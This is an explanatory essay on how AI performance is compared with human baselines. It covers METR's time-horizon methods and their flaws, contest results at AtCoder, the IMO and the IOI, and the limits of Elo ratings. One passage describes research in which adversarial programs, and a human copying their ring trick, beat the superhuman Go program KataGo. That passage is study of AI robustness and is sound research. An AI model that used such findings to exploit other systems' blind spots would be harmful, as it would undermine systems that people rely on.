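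### How long machines took to cross the range

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the development of AI, looked for evidence in how long machines took to go from reaching a low human level at a task to passing a high one. *Range of human performance* lists the group's studies of chess, Go, English draughts, the video game StarCraft and the diagnosis of diabetic eye disease. In draughts and Go, machines took more than 30 years to get from beginner to superhuman. On ImageNet, a test of recognising objects in photographs, they took three years to get from the level of an untrained person to that of a trained one.

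The long crossings are evidence that AI doesn't always pass through the human range quickly. But these are old results from systems built for one task each, and crossings have been much faster since 2023.

| Task | From | To | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| English draughts, Go | Beginner | Beyond the best players | More than 30 years each |
| ImageNet | Untrained person | Trained person | 3 years |
| GPQA (difficult science questions) | Slightly above skilled non-experts | Above the experts OpenAI recruited | About 10 months, 2023–2024 |
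| FrontierMath | Below the average team of mathematicians | Above the union of eight teams | At most 21 months, 2024–2026 |
| ARC-AGI-3 (unfamiliar video games) | Far below the average participant | About level with the median finisher or better | 6 months, 2026 |

On GPQA, AI scores rose from 39% for GPT-4 in 2023 to 78% for o1 in 2024. The FrontierMath scores come from different versions of the benchmark.

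On the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's trend line for technical benchmarks, AI took 29 months to go from average human performance to that of a domain expert. So modern general-purpose systems can improve that much in a few years or less, and in months on a single benchmark. This is much closer to Yudkowsky's picture than the history of draughts and Go is.

### Why years are a poor measure of distance

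How long AI takes to cross the range of human ability depends on both the width of that range and how fast AI is improving. If developers spend ten times as much on a problem, AI may cross the same range much sooner. In October 2015, Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European Go champion, and five months later it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. A well-funded team had improved the program quickly, while the range of ability among professional players hadn't narrowed.

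Computing power is a better measure than years, though still a rough one. If the computing power for a given price doubled every 18 months, it would have grown about a millionfold in 30 years. On that assumption, going from beginner to best player at draughts or Go took about a million times as much computing, as well as better programs. Epoch AI has estimated that the computing used to train leading AI models grew four- to fivefold a year up to 2024. At that pace, it would grow only about thirty- to fiftyfold in the 29 months between the average human and the domain expert.

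The recent crossing was shorter by this measure too. But the estimate leaves out the better training methods that developers found during those months. It also compares different parts of the human range, since a domain expert is a typical specialist, not a champion.

The measured time AI takes to cross the human range can change by decades depending on which skill levels are chosen as the ends of that range. In chess, 30 years passed between 1967, when the program Mac Hack entered human tournaments and played like an ordinary club member, and 1997, when Deep Blue beat Kasparov. The time would be much shorter if counted from when programs first beat strong masters. If the count ended when a program first beat a good amateur, machines would seem to have crossed the human range before they could threaten a grandmaster.

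The choice of tasks probably also makes recent crossings look shorter. Researchers tend to build a benchmark when AI systems are just beginning to make progress on a type of problem, and stop reporting it once scores approach 100%. Tasks on which AI has been stuck for decades rarely become popular benchmarks, so they are easy to leave out of a table like the one above.

Ratings and championships in chess and Go showed when machines passed ordinary professionals and when they passed the best. GPQA and FrontierMath have no baseline from the best specialists. Their recent results therefore show how long AI takes to go from non-expert to expert level, or from the level of one team of mathematicians to that of eight teams, but not how long it takes to go from the level of a typical expert to that of the best.

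## Did the people tested show the best they can do?

A specialist can do badly on a test for reasons that have little to do with ability. Researchers use "elicitation" to mean getting a person or an AI to perform as well as they can. With people, it depends on pay, time, tools, practice, how familiar the task is, and what they lose by giving up. The crowdworkers who earned $3.60 an hour on ReCoRD had little reason to read carefully, while TasteVal's experts had paid reading time before they began. A programmer in an unfamiliar codebase may spend an hour finding a file that a colleague would open at once. People who lose nothing by giving up will sometimes drop a hard problem they could have solved.

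Readers can't tell from the score alone which of these things went wrong, or whether the person couldn't do the task. Evaluators often put more effort into getting the best performance from the AI. Before METR tests an AI, it tries the AI on separate practice tasks, chooses the software that helps it work best and fixes spurious failures, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR then runs the AI six times on each task.

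### How METR times people

METR documented its human baselines unusually well, so we can see how the testing conditions affected them. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) defines an AI's 50% time horizon as the time people typically need for tasks that the AI completes half the time. An AI with a two-hour horizon has about an even chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person two hours, though the AI usually finishes several times faster.

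The original set had 170 tasks, almost all in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. The easiest, such as picking out a certain type of file from a list of four, take a few seconds. One of the hard ones, speeding up a program that tests trading strategies, takes about eight hours. For each AI, Kwa and colleagues fitted the formula

P(success) = σ(β(log h − log t)),

where t is the human time for a task, h is the AI's horizon, β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and σ is the same S-shaped curve as in Epoch AI's capability scale. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%.

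The human times came mostly from contractors with about five years of relevant experience, the majority of whom had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. METR's own employees did the tasks that take less than a minute. The contractors worked in the same computing environment as the AI systems, and METR recorded their screens to prevent cheating. AI tools were not allowed, except on seven machine-learning tasks.

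The people tested were paid well. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports pay of $50 to $100 an hour, plus bonuses of $25 to $150 an hour. A success bonus grew with the time a person had spent, and a speed bonus went to anyone who finished faster than everyone else tested. They had a strong reason to work fast on tasks they expected to finish.

METR's contractors had much less reason to persist when they got stuck. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that a contractor could earn more by guessing quickly or giving up and moving on to an easier task. METR also paid for at most eight hours on any one task, although it rated some tasks as taking up to 30 hours.

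### Why METR dropped the failures

On the longer tasks, 286 of 558 human attempts succeeded, and Kwa and colleagues used only the successes to calculate how long a task takes. They would have needed many more attempts at every task to work out how a person's chance of success rises with time. They also thought many of the failures had causes that don't apply to an AI, such as boredom, interruptions or a contractor with the wrong expertise.

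Leaving out failed attempts makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, an essay by someone who wrote one of the tasks, gives an example. Suppose one task takes people anywhere from 1 to 10 hours and another takes anywhere from 1 to 100 hours, with every duration equally likely. If everyone stops at eight hours, the successful times look the same for both tasks and average about four and a half hours, but the success rate would be 78% for the first task and 7% for the second.

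When several people completed a task, Kwa and colleagues took the geometric mean of their times. For two people, this is the square root of the product of their times, so one hour and four hours give two hours, whereas the ordinary average is two and a half. People's times tend to include a few very long ones, which pull up an ordinary average. The geometric mean also predicted AI success better.

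In most tests, failing to elicit people's best work makes the AI look better by comparison, because it lowers the score the AI has to beat. Time horizons can be biased in either direction. If baseliners work slowly, the tasks are recorded as taking longer and the AI's horizon rises. If the slower baseliners quit, only the faster people's times remain and the horizon falls.

### A contractor's hour and a maintainer's hour

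Familiarity with the work made a larger difference than any of these choices. Kwa and colleagues gave contractors a few real problems from one of METR's code repositories. The staff who maintained the code fixed one problem in 5 minutes, while a contractor took 81. On a harder problem, the staff took 20 minutes and a contractor took 113, and the contractor's solution still needed changes before METR could use it. Across the problems, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff.

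The AI systems' results on these problems were consistent with the contractors' times, but worse than the maintainers' times would predict. This is only suggestive because there were so few problems, but it supports METR's advice to read a two-hour task as two hours of work for a new hire or freelancer. METR thinks its times probably overestimate how long an expert who knows the project would need.

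Some of the measured time also had little to do with the task itself. Kwa and colleagues watched 50 recordings and found that on short tasks (5 to 15 minutes), people spent between a quarter and three quarters of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. This may help explain why Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, later found that for tasks of 2 to 30 minutes, how long a task took people had almost no relation to how hard it was for AI systems. An AI could therefore go from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

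### How far the conventions can move the result

In a January 2026 note for METR, one of the researchers behind the time-horizon paper wrote that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster than the baseliners, though METR has not measured by how much. The researcher added that different ways of calculating human times could change a horizon by a factor of more than 1.25. Using ordinary averages would lengthen the times by about 25%, and counting failures as evidence that a task takes longer would lengthen them further.

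A later reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), found that taking failed attempts into account raised AI time horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. But the horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

The growth rate is stable because an error that scales all task times equally also scales every AI's horizon equally. If a better group of engineers were twice as fast at everything, every AI's horizon would be half as long, and AI would reach any given horizon one doubling later, which is seven months at the rate in the original paper. If the group were ten times as fast, the delay would be about 23 months.

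This reasoning fails if the error depends on task length. ErnestScribbler points out that stronger baseliners may have done the harder tasks, and has asked METR for the data to check. If they did, the times recorded for hard tasks are too short relative to those for easy tasks, and AI has been improving faster than the published trend.

### The baseliners' own horizon

Kwa and colleagues also applied their formula to the baseliners and got a horizon of about an hour and a half, shorter than the 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3. People who can spend eight hours on a task should have a horizon of around eight hours.

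METR doesn't conclude that o3 had overtaken professional programmers. Kwa and colleagues consider the human figure "artificially low" because many failures seemed to result from the payment scheme. This is plausible, since the scheme rewarded people for moving on, but nobody has measured how many failures it caused. Some contractors failed because they lacked the expertise, and a larger bonus would not have helped them. To separate these two causes, METR would need to pay people to keep going and give them more than eight hours.

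### Comparing success rates directly

The essay *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, from early 2026, uses the failures that METR set aside. It compares the success rates of the baseliners and AI systems at each task length and finds the length at which the two curves cross. The AI is more reliable than the baseliners only on tasks shorter than that. GPT-5's 50% horizon was 137 minutes and the baseliners' was 98, but GPT-5 was more reliable on tasks of up to about four and a half hours.

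By this measure AI was improving much faster. The crossing point doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for METR's 50% horizon over the same period.

The crossing point can be at a very long task length if success falls at almost the same rate for the model and for people. Each time task length doubled, the odds of success (successes per failure) fell by about 44% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, 33% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 32% for people. Because the rates for Opus 4.5 and people were so close, their curves crossed at 444 billion minutes, or more than 800,000 years.

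The author warns against taking that figure literally. If Opus 4.5's odds of success had fallen by 33.6% per doubling of task length instead of 33.0%, the crossing point would have been nearly a thousand times shorter. A more reasonable reading is that Opus 4.5 was about as reliable as METR's baseliners, or better, at every task length in the set.

Whether the AI was as reliable as people trying their best is a separate question. The baseliners' curve gives them a 22% chance of succeeding at a 16-hour task, so the author repeated the calculation for a hypothetical group with a 50% chance. The table shows the success rates these curves imply.

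| Length of task | METR's baseliners | Imaginary stronger group | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 84% | 87% | 91% |
| 30 minutes | 66% | 78% | 79% |
| 4 hours | 38% | 62% | 53% |
| 16 hours | 22% | 50% | 33% |

Against the stronger group, Opus 4.5's crossing point drops from 444 billion minutes to 35.9 minutes. So the same AI was ahead of people either on everything or only on tasks of up to about half an hour, depending on how much better people would have done with more time and a reason to persist. The stronger group is imaginary but plausible. Its 50% horizon of 16 hours is ten times what METR measured, but METR's participants had to stop after eight hours.

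The projected date of human parity, when AI would match people at every task length, moved much less, from September to December 2026. For a group with an 80% chance at 16 hours, it moved to April 2027. In a comment on the essay, the author says that using the 50% group moves the date from early to late 2026, presumably because Opus 4.5 had already caught up with the measured baseline.

The dates are close together because the author fitted a hyperbola, a curve that rises to infinity at a definite date. Near that date, even a much higher human standard adds only a few months. The evidence for this shape was thin and, according to the author, sensitive to which AI systems are included. Extending the trend in how steeply AI success falls with task length, rather than the trend in crossing points, gives a date of around 2029. The forecast therefore depends little on whether the people tested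 showed their best, but only if the hyperbola is right.

### Tasks that take a working week

AI horizons have since grown well beyond the range in which METR timed people. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, March 2026) reported a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. By May, METR was warning that its existing tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

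In November, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) relays a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks they can finish is doubling every 3.6 months.

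This allows a rough check of the parity forecast. When the essay's curves are extended to a 40-hour task, METR's baseliners have a 15% chance of success, the group with a 50% chance at 16 hours has a 42% chance, and the group with an 80% chance at 16 hours has a 77% chance. If GPT-6 Astra succeeds half the time on such tasks, it is ahead of the first two groups and behind the third, which is about where the forecast put AI at the end of 2026.

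But METR has not timed people on 40-hour tasks under these conditions, so all three human figures are extrapolations from people who had at most eight hours. The November tasks also include more open-ended work than the earlier ones, and AI did worse on it, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and the AI systems were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. GPT-6 Astra's lead over the baseliners therefore applies to tasks whose answers a computer can check.

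### Times that nobody measured

METR relies on expert estimates for tasks that have no usable human completion time, of which there were 21 in the original paper. Kwa and colleagues based these estimates on similar tasks that people had completed and on quality-control runs, which followed looser rules than proper baselines.

Human times are estimated rather than measured for a much larger share of long tasks. METR (2026) expanded its set to 228 tasks in January and raised the number that take eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. It had measured human times for only five of the 31, one fewer than before. An AI's time horizon of 12 hours therefore depends mostly on specialists' estimates of how long people would need.

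*Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper* describes how METR made one of these estimates. No baseliner completed the author's task, so METR relied mainly on the hours reported by a playtester, whom the author had to recruit. Both the author and the playtester earned more if the playtester reported more hours. The author trusts the playtester but is wary of the incentive. METR's data also listed the easy version of the task at 18 hours and the hard version at 10, which can't be right if both figures are meant to measure difficulty.

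When the *Notes* left out every task with an estimated time, however, the overall trend hardly changed. One likely reason is that the AI systems of early 2025 failed almost all of these tasks. An AI that fails a task gets nearly the same horizon whether METR rates the task at 10 hours or 18. The *Notes* warned that this might not hold for later systems, and it no longer does, because today's AI systems often succeed on tasks of that length.

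In reply, one of the paper's authors wrote that METR had already spent over $150,000 on timing people, and would have liked baselines for every task but didn't expect to get them. Another said METR was most confident that horizons grow exponentially, less confident in the exact doubling time, even less in the exact horizons, and least confident about how far any of this applies to real software work. METR's January note adds a concern from a colleague, Tom Cunningham, that METR may have misjudged how much progress sped up in 2025 if the estimates for long tasks are consistently too high or too low.

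SWE-bench Verified is a set of real software problems for which annotators estimated how long an engineer with a few hours' experience of the code would take. Kwa and colleagues timed their contractors on some of these problems, and on the easiest ones the contractors took longer than estimated.

An error that is largest on easy tasks can distort the growth rate. Suppose a weak AI has a true horizon of 20 minutes and a newer one has a true horizon of 80 minutes, which is two doublings. If the estimates are four times too short for easy tasks but accurate for harder ones, the weak AI appears to have a horizon of 5 minutes, and the same progress looks like four doublings. With the annotators' estimates, AI horizons doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days on METR's own tasks for AI systems from 2024. Kwa and colleagues think the estimates may explain the difference.

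The annotators' estimates and the contractors' times may both be accurate, because they describe different people. The annotators had in mind an engineer who knew the code, while METR's contractors were new to it, and maintainers can be many times faster than contractors. Unlike a measurement, an estimate isn't affected by participants getting bored or leaving for a better-paid task. But without a record of anyone doing the work, it is hard to tell whether the specialist who made the estimate imagined a typical professional, an excellent one or someone who already knew the solution.

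*BRIDGE* (2026) proposes a cheaper method that needs no new human tests. It estimates a task's difficulty from how well AI systems do on it, then converts that into the time a person would need, using tasks on which people have already been timed. This could supply many missing human times, but it assumes that the same tasks are hard for people and AI systems, so it would be a poor way to find tasks on which they differ. Nguyen and Fithian also found that the conversion hardly works for tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes.

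### What STREAM asks developers to disclose

Outsiders could question METR's human baseline because METR had published its pay scheme, its failures and its time limits. Few AI developers report this much. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)*, the reporting standard for chemistry and biology tests, a report should at least give the time people had and the resources they could use, such as the internet or biological design software. To earn full credit, it should also explain what motivated them, say how long they actually spent on a typical question, and mention any signs that they weren't trying.

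The standard includes a sample answer with invented figures. In it, fifteen experts have up to eight hours and earn $200 an hour, with bonuses of $50 to $200 for high scores. They take 7.5 minutes per question on average, and 14 of the 15 rate their own effort at 8 out of 10 or higher. Self-rated effort is weak evidence, because few people tell an employer that they didn't try. Time per question is more useful, because specialists who spend two minutes on a problem that should take an hour have probably guessed.

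The time people are given should depend on the danger the test is about. *STREAM (ChemBio)* recommends that evaluators often imitate the conditions of the people who might cause harm. Someone determined to make a weapon wouldn't stop after an afternoon, so a baseline from an afternoon's work could overstate how much an AI improves on human ability.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* warns that a human group whose abilities are poorly elicited can produce an artificially low baseline and lead a developer to overstate an AI's risk. Suppose virologists score 40% on a test when they hurry but would score 70% with better pay and more time. An AI that scores 55% would appear to exceed expert ability, and its developer might restrict or delay it even though the virologists could outscore it.

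## Do contests find the best people?

Contests avoid many of the elicitation problems that lower other human baselines, because serious contestants have often trained for years and badly want to win. Someone who gives up in a contest usually loses, whereas METR's contractors could earn more by giving up on a hard task. Contests also bring strong people forward without an evaluator having to know who they are. Where a skill has a well-established contest, its results are the best available evidence about the top of human ability.

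### From a thousand entrants to a dozen finalists

AtCoder, a Japanese platform for programming competitions, selects people for its annual finals in Tokyo based on their results in earlier contests. About 1,000 programmers enter each of its regular optimisation contests, according to Sakana AI, a company whose AI agent takes part. AtCoder invites around a dozen people to each division of the finals.

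Repeated contests identify the most skilled people more reliably than a single contest, because luck affects each result. Suppose that 10,000 people enter, that their skill follows a normal curve, and that luck on the day varies as much as skill does. The most skilled entrant will typically be about 3.9 standard deviations above the average in skill. The winner of one contest will typically be only about 2.7 above average, but the person with the best average score over ten contests will be about 3.7 above. The most skilled of 12 entrants picked at random would be only about 1.6 above.

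The prizes also reward winning far more than placing second or third. AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Algorithm* (2026) lists 1,000,000 yen for the winner, 300,000 for second place and 100,000 for third.

### People, skills and hours that contests leave out

A contest can only find the best of those who enter. Contestants at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) must be under 20, which excludes almost every professional mathematician. AtCoder has no such rule, but not every highly paid engineer will spend years practising contest problems for a first prize of roughly 6,000 euros.

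Politics and geography have also kept people out of contests. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (Beheim, 2025) analyzes more than 118,000 human games of Go played since 1600. Almost all the games from before 1945 came from Japan. Prominent Chinese players vanished from the records in the 1960s, when the Cultural Revolution made the game politically unpopular. The strongest player of 1965 was therefore the strongest among people who were free to play. Chess had a milder version of this problem until computers and the internet made strong opponents and game records available everywhere. *Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, 2024) gives the example of Magnus Carlsen, who became the world's top player even though Norway had little chess tradition.

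Many skills, such as running a hospital ward or choosing a research problem worth ten years of work, have no contest. A contest needs tasks that people can finish quickly and judges can score without much argument. Developers can also train AI systems more easily on tasks like these, because they can check the answers automatically. AI may therefore overtake contest champions before it overtakes the best people at other kinds of work, and a list of its contest wins would make it look more capable than it is.

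Contests are also short. AtCoder's optimisation contests last between four hours and two weeks, and the teams in the FrontierMath competition had 4.5 hours. The winner may not be the person who would do best if given a year.

### Two finals in Tokyo

AtCoder's finals have two divisions. In the heuristic division, everyone works on one optimisation problem that has no practical exact solution, and the best approximation wins. In the algorithm division, contestants have to find efficient exact solutions to several mathematical problems.

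In 2025 an OpenAI system entered the ten-hour heuristic final. heise online's *AI loses in coding duel* (2025) reports a field of twelve, all using identical hardware. Przemysław Dębiak, a Polish programmer who had worked at OpenAI, came first and the AI came second. GovTech's *Can humans prevail against AI in coding competitions?* (2025) gives their scores as 1,812,272,558,909 and 1,654,675,725,406, a margin of about 9.5%.

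The order of the two scores is more informative than the margin. The points come from a formula written for that one problem, and another reasonable formula could have turned the same two programs' results into a gap of 1% or 50%. The order is also weak evidence, because a single problem decided it. Dębiak had hardly slept during three days of competitions and might have done better rested. On the other hand, the AI had only one entry against about a dozen from people, and it beat all but the best of them.

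By contrast, OpenAI's system easily won the 2026 final. Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026) reports that it did so even though the organisers chose a heuristic problem meant to favour people, and extended the contest over two days. Dębiak said the system "completely demolished human competitors".

The next day it won the algorithm division, which OpenAI's systems had not been good enough to enter a year earlier. It solved all five problems in the seven hours allowed, including two that none of the 12 finalists solved.

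| Problem | Points | OpenAI's system | Any of the 12 finalists |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | Solved | Solved |
| B | 900 | Solved | Solved |
| C | 1,500 | Solved | Not solved |
| D | 2,500 | Solved | Solved |
| E | 2,500 | Solved | Not solved |
| Total | 8,300 | 8,300 | 4,300 |

The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026) gives the runner-up's score as 4,300. Only problems A, B and D add up to that, so the runner-up solved every problem that any finalist solved. The best individual score and the union score were the same, so the AI beat the 12 finalists together by the same margin as it beat the best of them. This is much stronger evidence than a win over a few hired professionals, because the finalists were among the best in the world at exactly this task.

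No finalist solved Problem C, though the AI solved it quickly. The finalists may have found it harder than AtCoder expected, or they may have spent their time on D because it was worth 1,000 points more. The AI needed about three hours for D and longer for E. It had no internet access, but its software let it use extra computing power during the contest, so the two sides had equal time but not equal resources. OpenAI sponsored the event.

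### Would a few more days have been enough?

After the 2026 heuristic final, Dębiak, an expert well placed to judge, guessed that people would need at least a few more days to match the AI's score, but stressed that the number was hard to predict.

If Dębiak is right, people could still have reached the AI's result, only more slowly. If they had needed three more days, they would have taken five days to do what the AI did in two, making the AI 2.5 times as fast. That speed might be decisive for a company with a deadline, but it is a different achievement from finding a solution that no person could find in a lifetime. It is also unclear whether the finalists could have solved the two unsolved algorithm problems with more time, since they had only seven hours for all five.

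"At least a few" could also mean far more than three. Improvements on an optimisation problem usually come quickly at first and then slow down, so a person who has closed half the gap in a day may need much longer to close the rest. The AI would probably improve with more time too, so a fair five-day comparison would give both the full five days.

AtCoder could test the guess fairly easily, because it already runs two-week contests. It could keep a final open for that long, hide the AI's solution and record how the finalists' best score rises. If they passed the AI's two-day score on the fifth day, its lead would have come mainly from speed. If they were still behind after two weeks, it would be much harder to argue that people had run out of time.

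### One win against 804 people

In December 2025, Sakana AI's agent came first in a regular four-hour AtCoder contest against 804 people. The problem was to plan production with machines that make apples and machines that make other machines. The agent called two commercial language models nearly 4,800 times, at a total cost of about $1,300, and found an approach the problem's author had not anticipated.

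If an AI beats 804 randomly chosen people, the formula for small samples gives a 95% upper bound of about 0.4% on the share of people who would still beat it. But that bound applies only to one problem on one day. The agent had never won before, and its results over all the contests it had entered corresponded to a rating of 2592, or 66th place among AtCoder's active users.

Sakana AI had been improving the agent, so its rating may lag behind its ability. But the win may also have depended on the format. Yoichi Iwata, who oversees these contests at AtCoder, says the agent's speed at writing and tuning programs has helped it most in short contests. The field of 804 is also less impressive beside the field of 12 than it sounds, because most of the 804 would have had little chance of reaching the finals.

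### When the best score is full marks

The IMO is much better known than AtCoder, but by 2026 its problems had become too easy to show whether the best AI systems or the best contestants were stronger. The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* reports that systems from the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu each scored 100%. The MAA's *Team USA Takes Second Place at 67th IMO* (2026) reports that seven of the 666 contestants did too.

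The seven students and the two systems all scored 42 out of 42, so a ceiling effect hides whether the students were better, equal or far behind. An investor who gave the questions to four other AI systems reported that each also scored 42. The result does show that the systems are better at Olympiad problems than about 99% of the contestants.

A contest is more informative when only one side reaches the maximum. At the 2025 world finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems and the best team of university students solved 11. The AI came first by one problem, but the contest didn't measure how many harder problems it could have solved. The score of 12 also combined the results of two models, because GPT-5 solved 11 problems and a second, experimental model solved the last one after nine submissions.

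At the 2026 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for school pupils, neither people nor AI reached the maximum of 600 points. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ginsburg, 2026) reports 535.4 points for a system that was built for the contest and worked under the same limits on time, internet access and submissions as the contestants.

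| Contest | Best human result | AI result | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMO 2026 | 42 (seven people) | 42 | 42 |
| ICPC 2025 | 11 problems (a team) | 12 | 12 |
| AtCoder algorithm final 2026 | 4,300 | 8,300 | 8,300 |
| IOI 2026 | 498.27 | 535.4 | 600 |

The IOI is the only one of the four that measured the whole gap, which was about 37 points, but the human figure is still one teenager's score over two days. Global Times' *China tops medal table at International Olympiad in Informatics* (2026) reports that the winner, Xu Qiwen, was unhappy with the first day and recovered on the second. The winning score may therefore be lower than what Xu could achieve on two good days. Nearly 400 pupils took part, but adult programmers were not eligible.

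### What Elo ratings can measure

Games such as chess and Go have no maximum score, because a player only has to beat the opponent. If two players' Elo ratings differ by d points, the weaker one's expected score per game is

1/(1 + 10^(d/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. With equal ratings, d is 0 and the expected score is 50%. With a gap of 400 points it is 1/(1 + 10), or about 9%. With a gap of 800 points it is 1/101, or about 1%.

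The same formula gives a rating gap from a set of results. If the stronger player scores a share s of the points, the gap is

d = 400 × log₁₀(s/(1 − s)).

*How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* (Gobet and Sala, 2019) describes two matches that show where the formula works and where it fails. AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from Google DeepMind, beat an earlier version called AlphaGo Master by 89 games to 11, so s is 0.89 and the gap is about 360 points. AlphaGo Master had beaten Ke Jie, then the world's top player, by three games to none. For that match s is 1, and the formula divides by zero. A larger gap always fits a clean sweep better than a smaller one, so games that an AI never loses or draws can't give it a finite rating.

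By the formula for small samples, winning n games in a row gives a lower limit, at 95% confidence, of 0.05^(1/n) for an AI's true chance of winning each game.

| Games won in a row | Smallest rating gap that the wins allow (95% bound) |
|---|---|
| 3 | 94 points below the opponent |
| 20 | about 320 points above |
| 100 | about 610 points above |
| 1,000 | about 1,010 points above |

The match against Ke Jie alone was therefore compatible with the program being slightly weaker than him. ELF OpenGo, another Go program, won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 professionals, which is much better evidence. But establishing a lead of 1,000 rating points would take about a thousand wins, and no champion will play that many games they expect to lose.

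Researchers get around this by having programs play each other. Beheim writes that no human Go player has passed a rating of 3,900 and that AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185. The gap implies that the best human would win about one game in 1,600, but nobody has observed this. The estimate relies on a chain of programs, each rated against others that it sometimes beats and sometimes loses to, and only the weaker programs can be rated against people. It assumes that differences in strength add up along the chain, so that a program far above one that beats people would beat people even more reliably.

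### Amateurs against the strongest Go programs

That assumption can fail badly. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program solely to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. Their program won more than 97% of its games even when KataGo searched deeply enough to be far stronger than any person.

In Go, a player captures a group of stones by surrounding it completely. The attacking program lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then surrounded the ring. KataGo often rated its chance of winning above 99% until a move or so before it lost the group.

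People could use the trick too. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur player on the team, studied the attacking program's games and then played without a computer's help. Pelrine won over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, and also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start. A professional given that head start would beat practically any human or machine.

The attacking program was otherwise a poor player and lost to amateurs. By the Elo formula, its 97% win rate against KataGo puts it about 600 points higher. But KataGo ranks above the professionals, who rank above the amateurs, who rank above the attacking program. No set of ratings can fit all of these rankings.

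KataGo can therefore be weaker against some opponents than its average strength suggests. It is superhuman by a wide margin against people who play normally, but people can beat it, or at least could beat the versions that Wang and colleagues tested. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tried three defences against this weakness, including nine rounds of training KataGo against ever newer attackers. The defended programs coped with the old attacks, but newly trained attackers beat them, mostly with variations on the same ring. One attacker won 56% of its games against a KataGo version from May 2024 that was searching very deeply.

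Pelrine's wins relied on a weakness that a computer had found after long training against KataGo's own network. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the weakness before. Ordinary play had not exposed it, so years of contest victories are weak evidence that an AI has no such weaknesses.

Human experts aren't necessarily good at guessing where those flaws are. The person who wrote the problem on which Sakana AI's agent won had expected it to be hard for language models, and AtCoder's organisers chose their 2026 heuristic problem to favour people, but both were wrong about the effect. A computer search like the one by Wang and colleagues may be a better way to find tasks on which people can still win.

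### Does the human best stay still?

Elo ratings can't show whether the best people are getting better, because if everyone improves equally, the gaps between them stay the same. Measuring their play against an outside standard can show this. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) used KataGo to assess more than 5.8 million moves from the first 60 moves of games that professional Go players played between 1950 and 2021.

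For each move, KataGo estimated the player's chance of winning after the move played and after the move KataGo would have chosen. The quality score is 100 minus the difference in percentage points. If KataGo's move would give a 55% chance and the professional's gives 52%, the professional scores 97.

The quality of play hardly changed for 66 years, but it rose sharply after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016 and strong programs became widely available. Players also left familiar sequences earlier in the game. Shin and colleagues looked separately at the first move in each game that produced a sequence not seen in any earlier game. These new moves improved by about 1.1 points, compared with 0.6 for other moves. They had been about 0.6 points worse than other moves before 2016, and were about 0.1 points worse afterwards. These gains are small for one move, but they add up because each player makes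 30 of the first 60 moves.

Memorising the programs' favourite moves can't explain all of the professionals' improvement. When Shin and colleagues removed the roughly 40% of moves that matched KataGo's choice, they found that the rest had also improved. So had moves between the 21st and the 50th, by which point almost every game has reached a position that nobody has seen before.

People who study with programs like KataGo may come to play in a style that KataGo scores highly, so its scores are not a neutral measure of their skill. But other evidence also suggests that the programs made players better. Bilalić and colleagues cite a study in which Korean players who had no access to the new programs during military service did not improve significantly, while players with access did. Another study they cite found that the gains levelled off in less than two years.

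Beheim found that AlphaGo's arrival had only a modest, brief effect on players' first two moves. This is compatible with the results of Shin and colleagues, because a player can open a game in the usual way and still play the next 50 moves better.

In chess, by contrast, Bilalić and colleagues examined 11.6 million decisions by elite players and found that quality rose steadily over four decades, mostly without sudden jumps. The exception was the youngest top players, who improved markedly in the late 1990s, when powerful home computers and the internet spread. The record age for earning the grandmaster title, the highest in chess, fell by only two months between 1958 and 1991, to 15 years and 4 months, but had dropped to 12 years and 7 months by 2002. Newer programs based on neural networks have so far had no significant effect on the best players.

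A baseline made of champions should therefore state when their ability was measured. Go professionals played measurably better in 2021, after learning from Go programs, than in 2016, when AlphaGo overtook them. They were still far behind the programs. Programmers may now improve in the same way, since AtCoder's 12 finalists can study AI solutions to problems that none of them solved.
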